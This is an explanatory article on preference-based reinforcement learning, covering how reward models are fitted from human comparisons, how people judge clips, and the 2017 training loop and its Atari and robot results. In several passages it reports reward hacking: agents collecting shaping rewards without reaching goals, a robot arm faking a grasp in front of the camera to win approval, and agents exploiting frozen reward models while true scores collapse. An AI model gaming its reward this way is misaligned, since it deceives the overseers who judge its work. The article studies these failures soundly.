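# Preference-based reinforcement learning: learning from few human comparisons and explaining what was learned

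## Learning from comparisons instead of a written reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer agent from human judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, usually guided by a formula that its designer writes to score its behaviour. In the preference-based form, a person instead watches pairs of short video clips and picks the better clip in each pair. A program fits a scoring formula to those picks, and the agent practises until it does well on that formula. The method was developed on simulated robots and video games, and a version of it later became a standard step in training large language models.

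### A one-legged robot

A simulated robot called the Hopper can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, its reference page in a widely used library of training environments, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and one foot, joined by three hinges. At every step the agent receives a *state*, which for the Hopper is eleven numbers: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and the three joints, and six velocities. The agent responds with an *action*, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at the hinges. The simulator then calculates how the body moves over the next 0.008 seconds and returns a new state.

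The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. In recent work it is nearly always a neural network. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. For the Hopper, a run lasts at most 1,000 steps by default, or eight simulated seconds. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory that a person can watch as a clip.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment also returns a *reward* after each action, a single number. The Hopper's standard task is to hop forwards, and its built-in reward is one point for every step on which the robot is still upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small charge for large torques. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over a segment or trajectory. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the return of a trajectory $\tau$ with $H$ steps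 as

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (with $\gamma = 1$ it is a plain sum). Training means adjusting the policy until the return it can expect is as high as possible.

Suppose someone wants the Hopper to do a backflip. The default settings rule this out by ending a run as soon as the torso leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from upright. The built-in reward doesn't help either, so someone has to supply a different one.

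### Why rewards are hard to write

Researchers at OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of a joint project with DeepMind, gives the formula that they arrived at after two hours:

$$r = \text{backward spin} \times (1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b)$$

Here $h$ is the height of the torso, $p$ is the sum of torque times turning speed over the three hinges, and $b$ is how fast the robot slides backwards. The robot learned to flip with this reward, but the team found the flip "a lot less elegant" than one learned from human comparisons. The formula took two hours, which is unsurprising because each coefficient is a guess about how much height or effort is worth relative to spin. The formula also has no term for the landing.

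A backflip is easy to describe in terms of spin and height. But it is not clear how to construct a reward for clearing a table or scrambling an egg from a robot's sensor readings, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Sometimes the numbers in a reward are also close to arbitrary. For example, the designers of one simulated medical treatment had to assign a value to the patient's death, and chose −60.

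A second difficulty concerns learning more than description. A reward that matched the goal of doing a backflip would give one point for a completed flip and nothing otherwise, but a robot that starts by moving at random would almost never earn that point. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards for things that usually accompany success, which is called reward shaping. Kaufmann and colleagues report that this can lead some agents to collect the intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others to quit a game early to avoid losing points. This is usually called *reward hacking*. The agent maximises the reward as written, but that reward does not capture what the designer wanted.

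### Showing, scoring, comparing

A person who cannot write the reward might instead show the agent what to do. The two standard ways to use such demonstrations are behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, and inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. Both need good demonstrations, and few people could produce a backflip by controlling three hinge torques by hand. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about any robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. Kaufmann and colleagues add that an agent trained this way struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

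Even when people can demonstrate a task, they can't pay attention to every part of it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a knife across a kitchen and keeps the knife well away from the hot stove, but not reliably away from every person. They propose that the robot then ask for comparisons about whatever the teacher neglected in the demonstrations, because picking one of two options takes little effort.

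The person could also score one clip at a time out of ten. A score carries more information than a choice between two clips, so there must be another reason to prefer comparisons. The best evidence comes from outside robotics. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. Some participants estimated numbers (the distance between two cities, the age of a person in a photograph) and others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the estimates into orderings so that they could count both groups' errors the same way.

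Participants who compared items directly were faster and more accurate in all seven tasks than those who scored them, which suggests that people don't compare things by first scoring each one in their heads. On distances between cities, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time and orderings derived from scores 46% of the time. The gap was much smaller for advertising taglines, at 29% against 31%, though these figures measure disagreement between participants because there was no right answer. Shah and colleagues also worked out when this advantage makes up for a comparison carrying less information than a score. Under standard statistical models, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate with either kind of answer as the number of answers grows, so the better choice depends on how much noisier scores are than comparisons for the task.

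For robot behaviour the evidence is thinner. Christiano and colleagues found that people were consistent much more easily when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially on continuous movement tasks, but they observed this incidentally, not in a controlled study. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that they are easier. Some recent results favour ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated segments of simulated movement and on the whole did not find it difficult. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as potentially less work than a comparison, and reserves comparisons for ranking the strongest candidates. Comparing is therefore a sensible default, and probably the better choice when the differences are subtle,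 but nobody has shown that it is always easier.

A drawback is that each comparison yields at most one bit of information, ignoring ties. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, calls learning from comparisons alone very inefficient because the method has to recover a continuous function of many variables from a series of binary answers.

### From robot swarms to language models

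Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two papers that appeared independently in 2011. One of them, *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), was motivated by robot swarms. An engineer wants a swarm to achieve a collective result, but it is rarely obvious what any single robot should do to bring it about. The engineer therefore can't write a reward for one robot or demonstrate its part, but can still tell a better run from a worse one.

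In each round of their method, the robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against the earlier ones. A program then sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into recurring situations and describes each run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each one. It looks for a weight for each situation so that the weighted sums rank the runs in the expert's order. The robot then searches for a new policy that has a high weighted sum and some novelty, and demonstrates it in the next round. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, while a search that used the expert's rankings directly, with no learned score, needed 140.

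Each weight indicates how much one kind of moment contributes to a good run. Akrour and colleagues noticed this, and ended by suggesting that an expert may like or dislike a fragment of a run rather than the whole run.

The other founding paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011), ranked the actions available in a given state instead of ranking whole policies. The following year, the group formalized the idea further in a framework where preferences need only form a partial order. Some pairs of trajectories may not be comparable, as when one medical treatment is more effective and another less toxic. To save the expert's time, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose each new demonstration by how useful the expert's verdict on it was likely to be. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent policy on two small test problems.

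These early systems scored behaviour with weighted sums of features and were used on small problems. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, the *reward model*, which gives each state and action a number meant to reflect the person's preferences. They used a second network for the policy and showed people clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs. The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

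Researchers later applied the method to language models with little change. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the person compares two replies to the same prompt. In this setting, the method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Many authors use that name interchangeably with preference-based reinforcement learning, but Kaufmann and colleagues use it for a broader family of methods that also includes learning from ratings, corrections and comments in plain language.

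### How researchers test these methods

Experiments can be online or offline. In *online* learning, the agent produces new behaviour while people are still labelling, so they can judge what it has most recently learned to do. In *offline* learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, people compare segments from that dataset, and the agent cannot try anything out until training ends. Offline learning suits cases where trial and error would be slow or dangerous, but people cannot compare behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

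In either form, human labels are slow to collect and hard to reproduce, so most studies replace the person with a *scripted teacher*, a program that adds up the benchmark's built-in reward over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. The agent never receives this *ground-truth reward*, but the researchers use it again at the end to score the finished policy. Scripted teachers have been used since the field began. In the 2011 maze experiment, the "expert" was a rule that favoured whichever run came closer to the goal or got there sooner, and declared a tie when the difference was small.

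A scripted teacher makes it practical to run hundreds of experiments, but it can replace people only on tasks where someone has already written a reward, and it is more consistent than people are. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes pairs of segments in which most human labellers preferred the one with the lower return, because movement that scores well can still look clumsy. They preferred it even though the screen displayed both returns as a guide for close calls. The eight participants in the 2026 rating study likewise often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. The effect on the final policy is less clear, since in that study agents trained on human ratings performed only slightly differently from agents trained on simulated ones.

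Five test beds account for most of the published results:

- Atari: classic video games, with the game score as the usual ground-truth reward.
- MuJoCo: a physics simulator, and by extension the standard movement tasks that run on it. Gymnasium lists eleven, among them the Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant.
- DeepMind Control: a further set of simulated bodies and tasks, also built on MuJoCo, with rewards on a common scale from 0 to 1 per step.
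- Meta-World: fifty tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.
- D4RL: fixed datasets of recorded behaviour for offline learning, many of them from the MuJoCo tasks.

### Two questions

Teaching a backflip took an hour of human comparisons, but Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, more than a person who wants to adjust a robot at home will sit through. *DAPPER* (2025), a study of four-legged walking robots, notes that people without expertise can potentially judge videos of a robot, but that the number of questions makes training impractically slow. Much of the research since 2017 has aimed to reduce the *label budget*, the number of comparisons a method may use.

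It is also hard to tell what the reward model has learned, because a comparison records which clip the person preferred but not why. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and the reward model learned to predict their approval. OpenAI also published videos of Atari games with a bar at the side showing how much approval the agent predicted at each moment. The bar shows when the prediction rose, but viewers still have to guess which feature of the scene raised it.

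The fewer comparisons a model learns from, the more important it is to check what it learned. A neural network trained on only a few hundred answers can match all of them and still assign reward to the wrong feature, a failure that Kaufmann and colleagues discuss as *causal confusion*.

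## Turning comparisons into a reward function

A reward model starts as a neural network with random weights, so its initial rewards for states and actions are meaningless. Training has to turn people's comparisons into a reward for every moment of behaviour. Most researchers do this as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by comparing them in pairs.

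### From an answer to a correction

Take two segments of equal length, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The reward model gives each step a predicted reward $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$, and the program adds these up to get a predicted return for each segment:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

There is no discounting here, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't mind whether something good happens early or late in the clip. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts the two returns into a probability that the person prefers the first segment:

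$$\hat P = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is 0.5 when they are equal and approaches 1 as the first return increases relative to the second. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

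Suppose the predicted returns are 3 and 2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives the first segment a probability of 0.73. The program then compares this prediction with the person's answer, using the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_1 \ln \hat P + \mu_2 \ln (1 - \hat P)\right].$$

Here $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the person chose the first segment, and the other way round if they chose the second. The loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, if they chose the first and $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31, if they chose the second. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

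The gradient of the loss shows what one answer does to the predicted rewards. When the person chooses the first segment,

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r(s_t, a_t)} = \begin{cases} -(1 - \hat P) & \text{for every step of } \sigma^1 \\ +(1 - \hat P) & \text{for every step of } \sigma^2. \end{cases}$$

Training moves against the gradient, so in the example it pushes every reward in the chosen clip up with a strength of 0.27 and every reward in the other clip down with the same strength. If the person had chosen the second clip, which the model predicted was less likely to be chosen, the pushes would have been in the opposite directions with a strength of 0.73.

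Each comparison pushes the predicted reward up equally for every step of the chosen clip and down equally for every step of the rejected one. If a person chose a backflip clip only for its landing, the run-up still gets as much credit. Because the same weights produce all the network's outputs, it cannot adjust the reward for each step separately. It therefore gives higher rewards to the kinds of state that appear often in chosen clips and rarely in rejected ones.

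Christiano and colleagues also had a scripted teacher reveal the true total reward of each segment and trained the network to predict that total. On the simulated robots, this worked much worse than predicting comparisons, even though the totals contained more information. They explain that the size of the rewards varies widely on these tasks, which makes exact totals hard to fit. On Atari, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

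### Ties, slips and averaging

If a person finds two clips equally good, the program records $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 0.5$. The loss is then lowest when the predicted returns are equal, so training moves them closer together. In the example above, a tie would produce a loss of 0.81, compared with the minimum of 0.69. If the person says they cannot compare the clips, the program discards the pair.

The formula already allows for some mistakes, but almost only between clips with similar returns. If the predicted returns differ by 10, it gives the worse clip a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A contractor who presses the wrong key on such a pair produces a loss of 10, and the network may distort many other predictions to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time:

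$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

For returns of 3 and 2, this lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71. The effect is much larger when the original probability is near 0 or 1. Every answer has a probability of at least 5%, so a single mistaken answer can't produce a loss above 3.

The method also trains an ensemble, usually of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the comparisons, which are used to check that the model isn't just memorising answers. The program rescales each model's rewards separately before averaging them, and disagreement between the models can also guide which pairs to ask about next. Finally, it shifts and rescales the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent trains on them. This doesn't contradict any answer, because the comparisons never fixed the zero point.

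### What the answers leave open

A one-second clip of the Hopper contains 125 steps. Adding 1 to the reward of every step raises the return of both clips in a comparison by 125, so the difference between them stays the same. Therefore, no number of comparisons between equally long clips can determine whether an ordinary step has a reward of −1 or +1.

This constant is harmless when every run lasts equally long, since it adds the same amount to every policy's return, but it matters a lot when the agent can end a run. An agent that loses a point per step until it reaches a goal will hurry there, but if it gains a point per step, it will avoid the goal for as long as it can. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found that the standard fit performed catastrophically in grid worlds of this kind unless they added a workaround.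 They suspect this is partly why researchers so often force all runs to the same length. Christiano and colleagues did so too, but their stated reason was that ending a run when the robot falls over gives the agent information about the task that no person has provided.

The scale of the rewards is also partly a convention. Doubling every reward makes the predicted choices more certain, but assuming that people are twice as noisy cancels the effect exactly. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes the noise level, so a reward difference of 1 always means that the option with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being chosen. Larger differences then mean that people choose more consistently.

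As a result, people who make mistakes in the way the formula describes reveal more than people who make none, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved formally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Knox and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one with equal chances of losing 10 points and winning 11. The risky action is better by half a point on average, but if the prize were only 9 points, the safe action would be better. A person who never errs ranks the outcomes identically in both cases (win, safe, lose), so the agent cannot learn from their answers which action to take. A person who errs more often on close calls would reveal how far apart the outcomes are.

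I would not rely on having this much information in practice, because estimating those error rates takes many repeated answers about the same pairs, and the errors must have exactly the assumed form.

The ambiguity that matters most for the rest of this subject is how reward is divided among the steps of a segment. Suppose one reward model gives the three steps of a segment rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1, 1 and 1. Both add up to 3, so both models predict the same answer with the same probability, and a comparison that includes this segment cannot distinguish them.

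Other comparisons can help separate the rewards of different kinds of steps if they include one kind without the others. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between fragments of every length, including comparisons of a single step with an empty fragment, would determine the reward of every possible step. In practice, there are only hundreds or thousands of answers. Each answer about a pair of one-second Hopper clips constrains only the difference between two sums of 125 rewards, which is a large part of why the method needs so many labels.

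Shorter clips would narrow the gap, but they have drawbacks. Christiano and colleagues tried single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks and found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. People also took a while to understand what was happening in even a very short clip. The team chose the shortest clips for which judging time increased in proportion to length.

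The same gap makes a learned reward hard to explain. If people compare only complete runs from the same starting point, the two reward models above could predict the same answer to every comparison, however many there were. The reason is a known result about *potential shaping*, which assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, these additions cancel along the run except at its two ends. For example, potentials of 0, −2, −1 and 0 turn rewards of 3, 0, 0 into 1, 1, 1.

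Potential shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, so watching the trained agent would not distinguish the two models either. One model attributes the reward to the first moment, and the other attributes it equally to all of them. Which one is learned depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the order of training, unless a method adds an assumption about how credit divides within a segment.

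### Do people add up rewards?

The standard model assumes that a person chooses between clips by their summed reward, with some noise. Knox and colleagues argue that people mostly choose on a different basis. For example, suppose an agent starts five steps from a goal and loses one point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another, two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either, but nearly anyone would choose the first.

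Their alternative is that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest return an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the highest it can expect after first taking action $a$. The regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

and the probability of choosing a segment follows the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret in place of summed reward. The agent that walks towards the goal has a regret of 0. The other has spent two points and still has seven steps to go, for a total cost of nine where five would have done, so its regret is 4.

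To test this on people, the researchers built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van loses a point or two per move, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants first learned these values as sums of money and drove the van themselves, then compared pairs of short paths. The final dataset contains 1,812 answers from 50 people. The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate how well each rule predicted the answers. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for always guessing 50%.

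The regret model's advantage in predicting people's answers is real but modest. Its loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving their actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, against 54% for summed reward, so both rules leave much of what people did unexplained. With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model, but with 180 or more, both always did.

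In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn to answer by whichever rule the algorithm assumes. They trained ten people to calculate summed reward and ten to calculate regret, then moved everyone to a new game. The training shifted people towards summed reward but not regret, possibly because calculating regret had tired them out. Yet the untrained group's answers fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted summed reward, which suggests that people already lean towards regret.

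Even the wording of the question had some effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward, in groups of nine. Asking which path showed better decision-making did not significantly shift answers towards regret in the same game. Both new questions improved the learned reward when the algorithm assumed the matching rule, which was summed reward for the first question and regret for the second.

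Teaching people to follow the algorithm's rule did not always help. In the game used for training, people taught to add up rewards did so reliably, but the reward functions learned from their answers were comparatively poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to summed-reward answers not fully determining the reward function. The human evidence comes from small grid games, an overlapping group of researchers, and participants who already knew the rewards. This evidence suggests that people are unlikely to judge by summing rewards alone, but it is a weak basis for predicting how they judge a video of a walking robot.

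### If the learned number is an advantage

The fitting procedure assigns a number to each step, and the only requirement is that the sums of these numbers predict people's answers. If people judge by regret, the numbers estimate the *optimal advantage*, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action in any state and negative for every other. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues analyzed what happens when a researcher then uses these numbers as rewards in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023).

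With a perfect estimate, the agent still learns the right behaviour. The highest total reward it can collect is zero, which it gets by taking a best action every time. It also learns faster, because it can tell from each reward whether the action was good, without waiting for later consequences. The agent would not even need reinforcement learning, since it could pick the action with the highest advantage in each state. This may be why the standard method works so well even though it describes people poorly.

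Real estimates contain errors, which bring back the problem of the undetermined constant. If the estimates are slightly too high, the agent may find a loop of states with a positive total reward and repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the run, whether or not it should. Knox and colleagues compared this mistaken use of the advantage as a reward with picking the highest-advantage action, in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of a run to the labelled segments brought the estimates closer to their correct level but did not remove the bias.

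The distinction also changes how to read a learned reward. Under the summed-reward account, a low value marks a bad moment in the clip, while under the regret account it means that a better action was available. A robot that is about to fall but does its best to recover should therefore score zero under the regret account, the same as one that is walking perfectly. Anyone who plots the reward over a clip to explain a preference needs to know which account the reward follows.

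### What the person believes will happen next

Regret also has a weakness, because people can judge how far a clip falls short of the best behaviour only if they know what the best behaviour is. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers the clip in which it heads left. An algorithm that assumes regret and uses a correct model of the grid, with no wraparound, infers that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

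They propose instead that people judge by *bootstrapped return*, which is the summed reward of the clip plus the future return the person expects from its last state. The algorithm learns the reward and the expectation as two separate functions, so a false belief about the grid affects the learned expectation but not the reward. They prove that the learned reward matches the person's goals if the person judges each clip by imagining how it would continue. The method also works if people only add up the rewards in each clip, because the learned expectation can then be zero everywhere.

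As evidence that people look ahead, Marklund and Van Roy cite Christiano and colleagues' finding that learned rewards were high for behaviour that usually comes just before a true reward. But that finding came from runs with 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, which only added up the rewards in each clip and did not account for later ones. Fitting the reward function could itself have produced the pattern by spreading credit over every step of a preferred clip.

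Two more recent proposals bring in the agent that produced the clip. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, agree that people may not know the optimal policy, and suggest that they extrapolate from what they are watching: the score is the clip's reward plus the return to expect if the same agent carries on. For the agent five steps from its goal, the rules compare as follows (without discounting):

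| How the person judges | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 |
| Negative regret | 0 | −4 |
| Bootstrapped return, with correct beliefs and the best behaviour from then on | −5 | −9 |
| Reward plus the same agent's expected future | −5, if it keeps going | below −9, if it keeps walking away |

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, keep regret but argue that optimal advantage is not quite the right measure of it. Optimal advantage scores each action as though the best possible agent would take over afterwards. When a dataset includes both good and bad agents, an algorithm that assumes this can mistake a bad agent's poor results for bad luck in the environment. Their method therefore replaces $Q^*$ with $Q^\pi$, the return that the recorded agent would achieve. This improved offline learning on Meta-World's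 robot-arm tasks, but it requires knowing which policy produced each segment.

The dispute extends to language models. Knox and colleagues note that when people compare single replies, each segment is one step long, so there is nothing to sum and the usual training procedure fits either account. The choice between accounts matters again when people judge part of a longer piece of reasoning. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that a reader judges a half-finished solution by where it seems to be heading and by what the writer could have done instead. Their regret-based training improved results on mathematical reasoning and on human preference datasets. These results are evidence that the objective trains models well, but only indirect evidence about how readers judge.

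Most benchmark results cannot help settle whether the summed-reward assumption holds for people, because the scripted teachers that supply the comparisons are programmed to follow it. On tasks where the reward arrives mainly at the end, these teachers even give answers that few people would give. Cho and colleagues show this for a bin-picking task, where a robot arm that has nearly finished the job can earn almost the same reward as one that has barely started.

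## Training the agent while people compare its behaviour

A reward model is only reliable for behaviour that resembles the clips people compared, and an agent in training soon starts behaving in new ways. The Hopper starts by collapsing, and comparisons between two ways of collapsing contain no information about how to land a flip. Online methods therefore keep collecting comparisons while the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues (2017) built the training loop that most later methods follow. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of labels the loop needed by changing how the agent explores and reuses its experience.

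### The 2017 loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour, favouring pairs on which the ensemble disagrees, and shows them to a person, who picks one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
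3. Another program refits the reward model to the answers and passes the new version back to the first process.

The third process makes the agent's problem harder, because the reward for the same action can change from one hour to the next. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from experience the current policy just produced and then discard it. Rewards from an outdated model don't stay in the training data for long, but the agent needs much more experience to learn.

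At the start, the policy is random and the reward model is untrained. A quarter of the comparisons for the simulated robots, and 500 for each Atari game, came from this random behaviour. On Atari, the researchers trained the reward model on these first answers before the agent began to learn, because an agent that follows meaningless rewards may get permanently stuck with a bad policy.

After that, people labelled less and less often. For the robots, the labelling rate after $T$ steps was proportional to

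$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000},$$

so it fell to half its initial value after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. This schedule gives the agent a reasonable reward early on and saves some labels for behaviour that appears later. On Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that older ones did not swamp the new ones.

### What the labellers did

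The labellers were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only what they saw in the clip and ignoring how the agent had got into its situation. For the Hopper, they were to prioritise movement to the right and use height to break ties. Atari labellers first played the game for five minutes.

These instructions encourage people to judge a clip by what happens within it, which is close to the summed-reward rule. So the 2017 results are poor evidence of how people judge clips without such instructions.

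People took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of these short clips, and a whole experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers removed the penalty for large torques from the robot tasks because a viewer cannot see torque. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen so that the reward model could not use it.

### Results on robots and Atari games

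With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight simulated robot tasks, although training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on the four-legged Ant, where human answers did significantly better. The researchers had told labellers on that task to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be useful reward shaping, so part of the human advantage came from those instructions.

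The comparison between human and scripted labels is only rough. Each scripted result is an average of five runs, but each human result is a single run. One of the researchers, not a contractor, labelled the Reacher and Cheetah tasks, and progress on the Hopper task was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

Agents trained with 3,300 scripted labels had mixed results on the seven Atari games. They matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q\*bert they eventually came close but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up.

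Agents trained on 5,500 human labels per game usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the shortfall: labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and bursts of labelling that concentrated the answers on a narrow range of behaviour. With human labels the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent learned better from human labels than from the game's own score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards doing so. Each human-label result comes from a single run, compared with three for each scripted-label result.

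The researchers then taught three behaviours for which no reward existed. Besides the Hopper's backflip, they trained the two-legged Half-Cheetah to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car to stay level with other cars with about 1,300. Because they made all the comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching them, these examples show that someone who understands the method can teach a new behaviour in about an hour, but not that a newcomer can.

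Christiano and colleagues thought there was already little to gain from reducing the number of labels further, because five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36 and the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. That argument applies to a laboratory that pays contractors, but less to someone who has to do the labelling themselves.

### Labels have to keep coming

To test which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, using scripted labels. When they collected every label at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early comparisons had captured only part of the game's reward, and the agent maximised that part.

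Even a well-trained reward model can fail if it stays fixed while an agent trains on it. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took the finished reward model from their best run on each of nine games, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better on any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model overvalued.

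When labelling continued during training, people could mark down reward hacking as soon as it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues found none that lasted. Their result is also a warning for anyone who wants to publish or reuse a learned reward, because a reward model that was good enough to train one agent with corrections along the way can still teach the wrong behaviour to another.

Compared with single frames, longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so the best length depends on whether a person's time grows with the number of questions or with the amount of video. Lee and colleagues later found that clips were also more helpful than single steps on a four-legged walking task.

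### Starting from demonstrations

Comparisons help little if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, points are rare, so most pairs of clips contain none and a scripted teacher rates the two clips as equal. Agents trained with comparisons alone made no progress on this game or on Private Eye.

Ibarz and colleagues addressed this by adding demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent learned to copy them before producing the clips for the first comparisons. The demonstrations stayed permanently in the agent's stored experience, and an extra term in its training objective kept the expert's actions rated above the alternatives. In some experiments, a program also paired each early clip with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as the winner. The 500 initial questions thus yielded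 1,000 additional comparisons without further human work.

With demonstrations, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

The demonstrations could also hurt performance. In Enduro, the expert played worse than the trained agents did, and copying that play held the agents back. In Breakout, the expert never tunnelled behind the wall, so automatically preferring the demonstrations made the agent worse.

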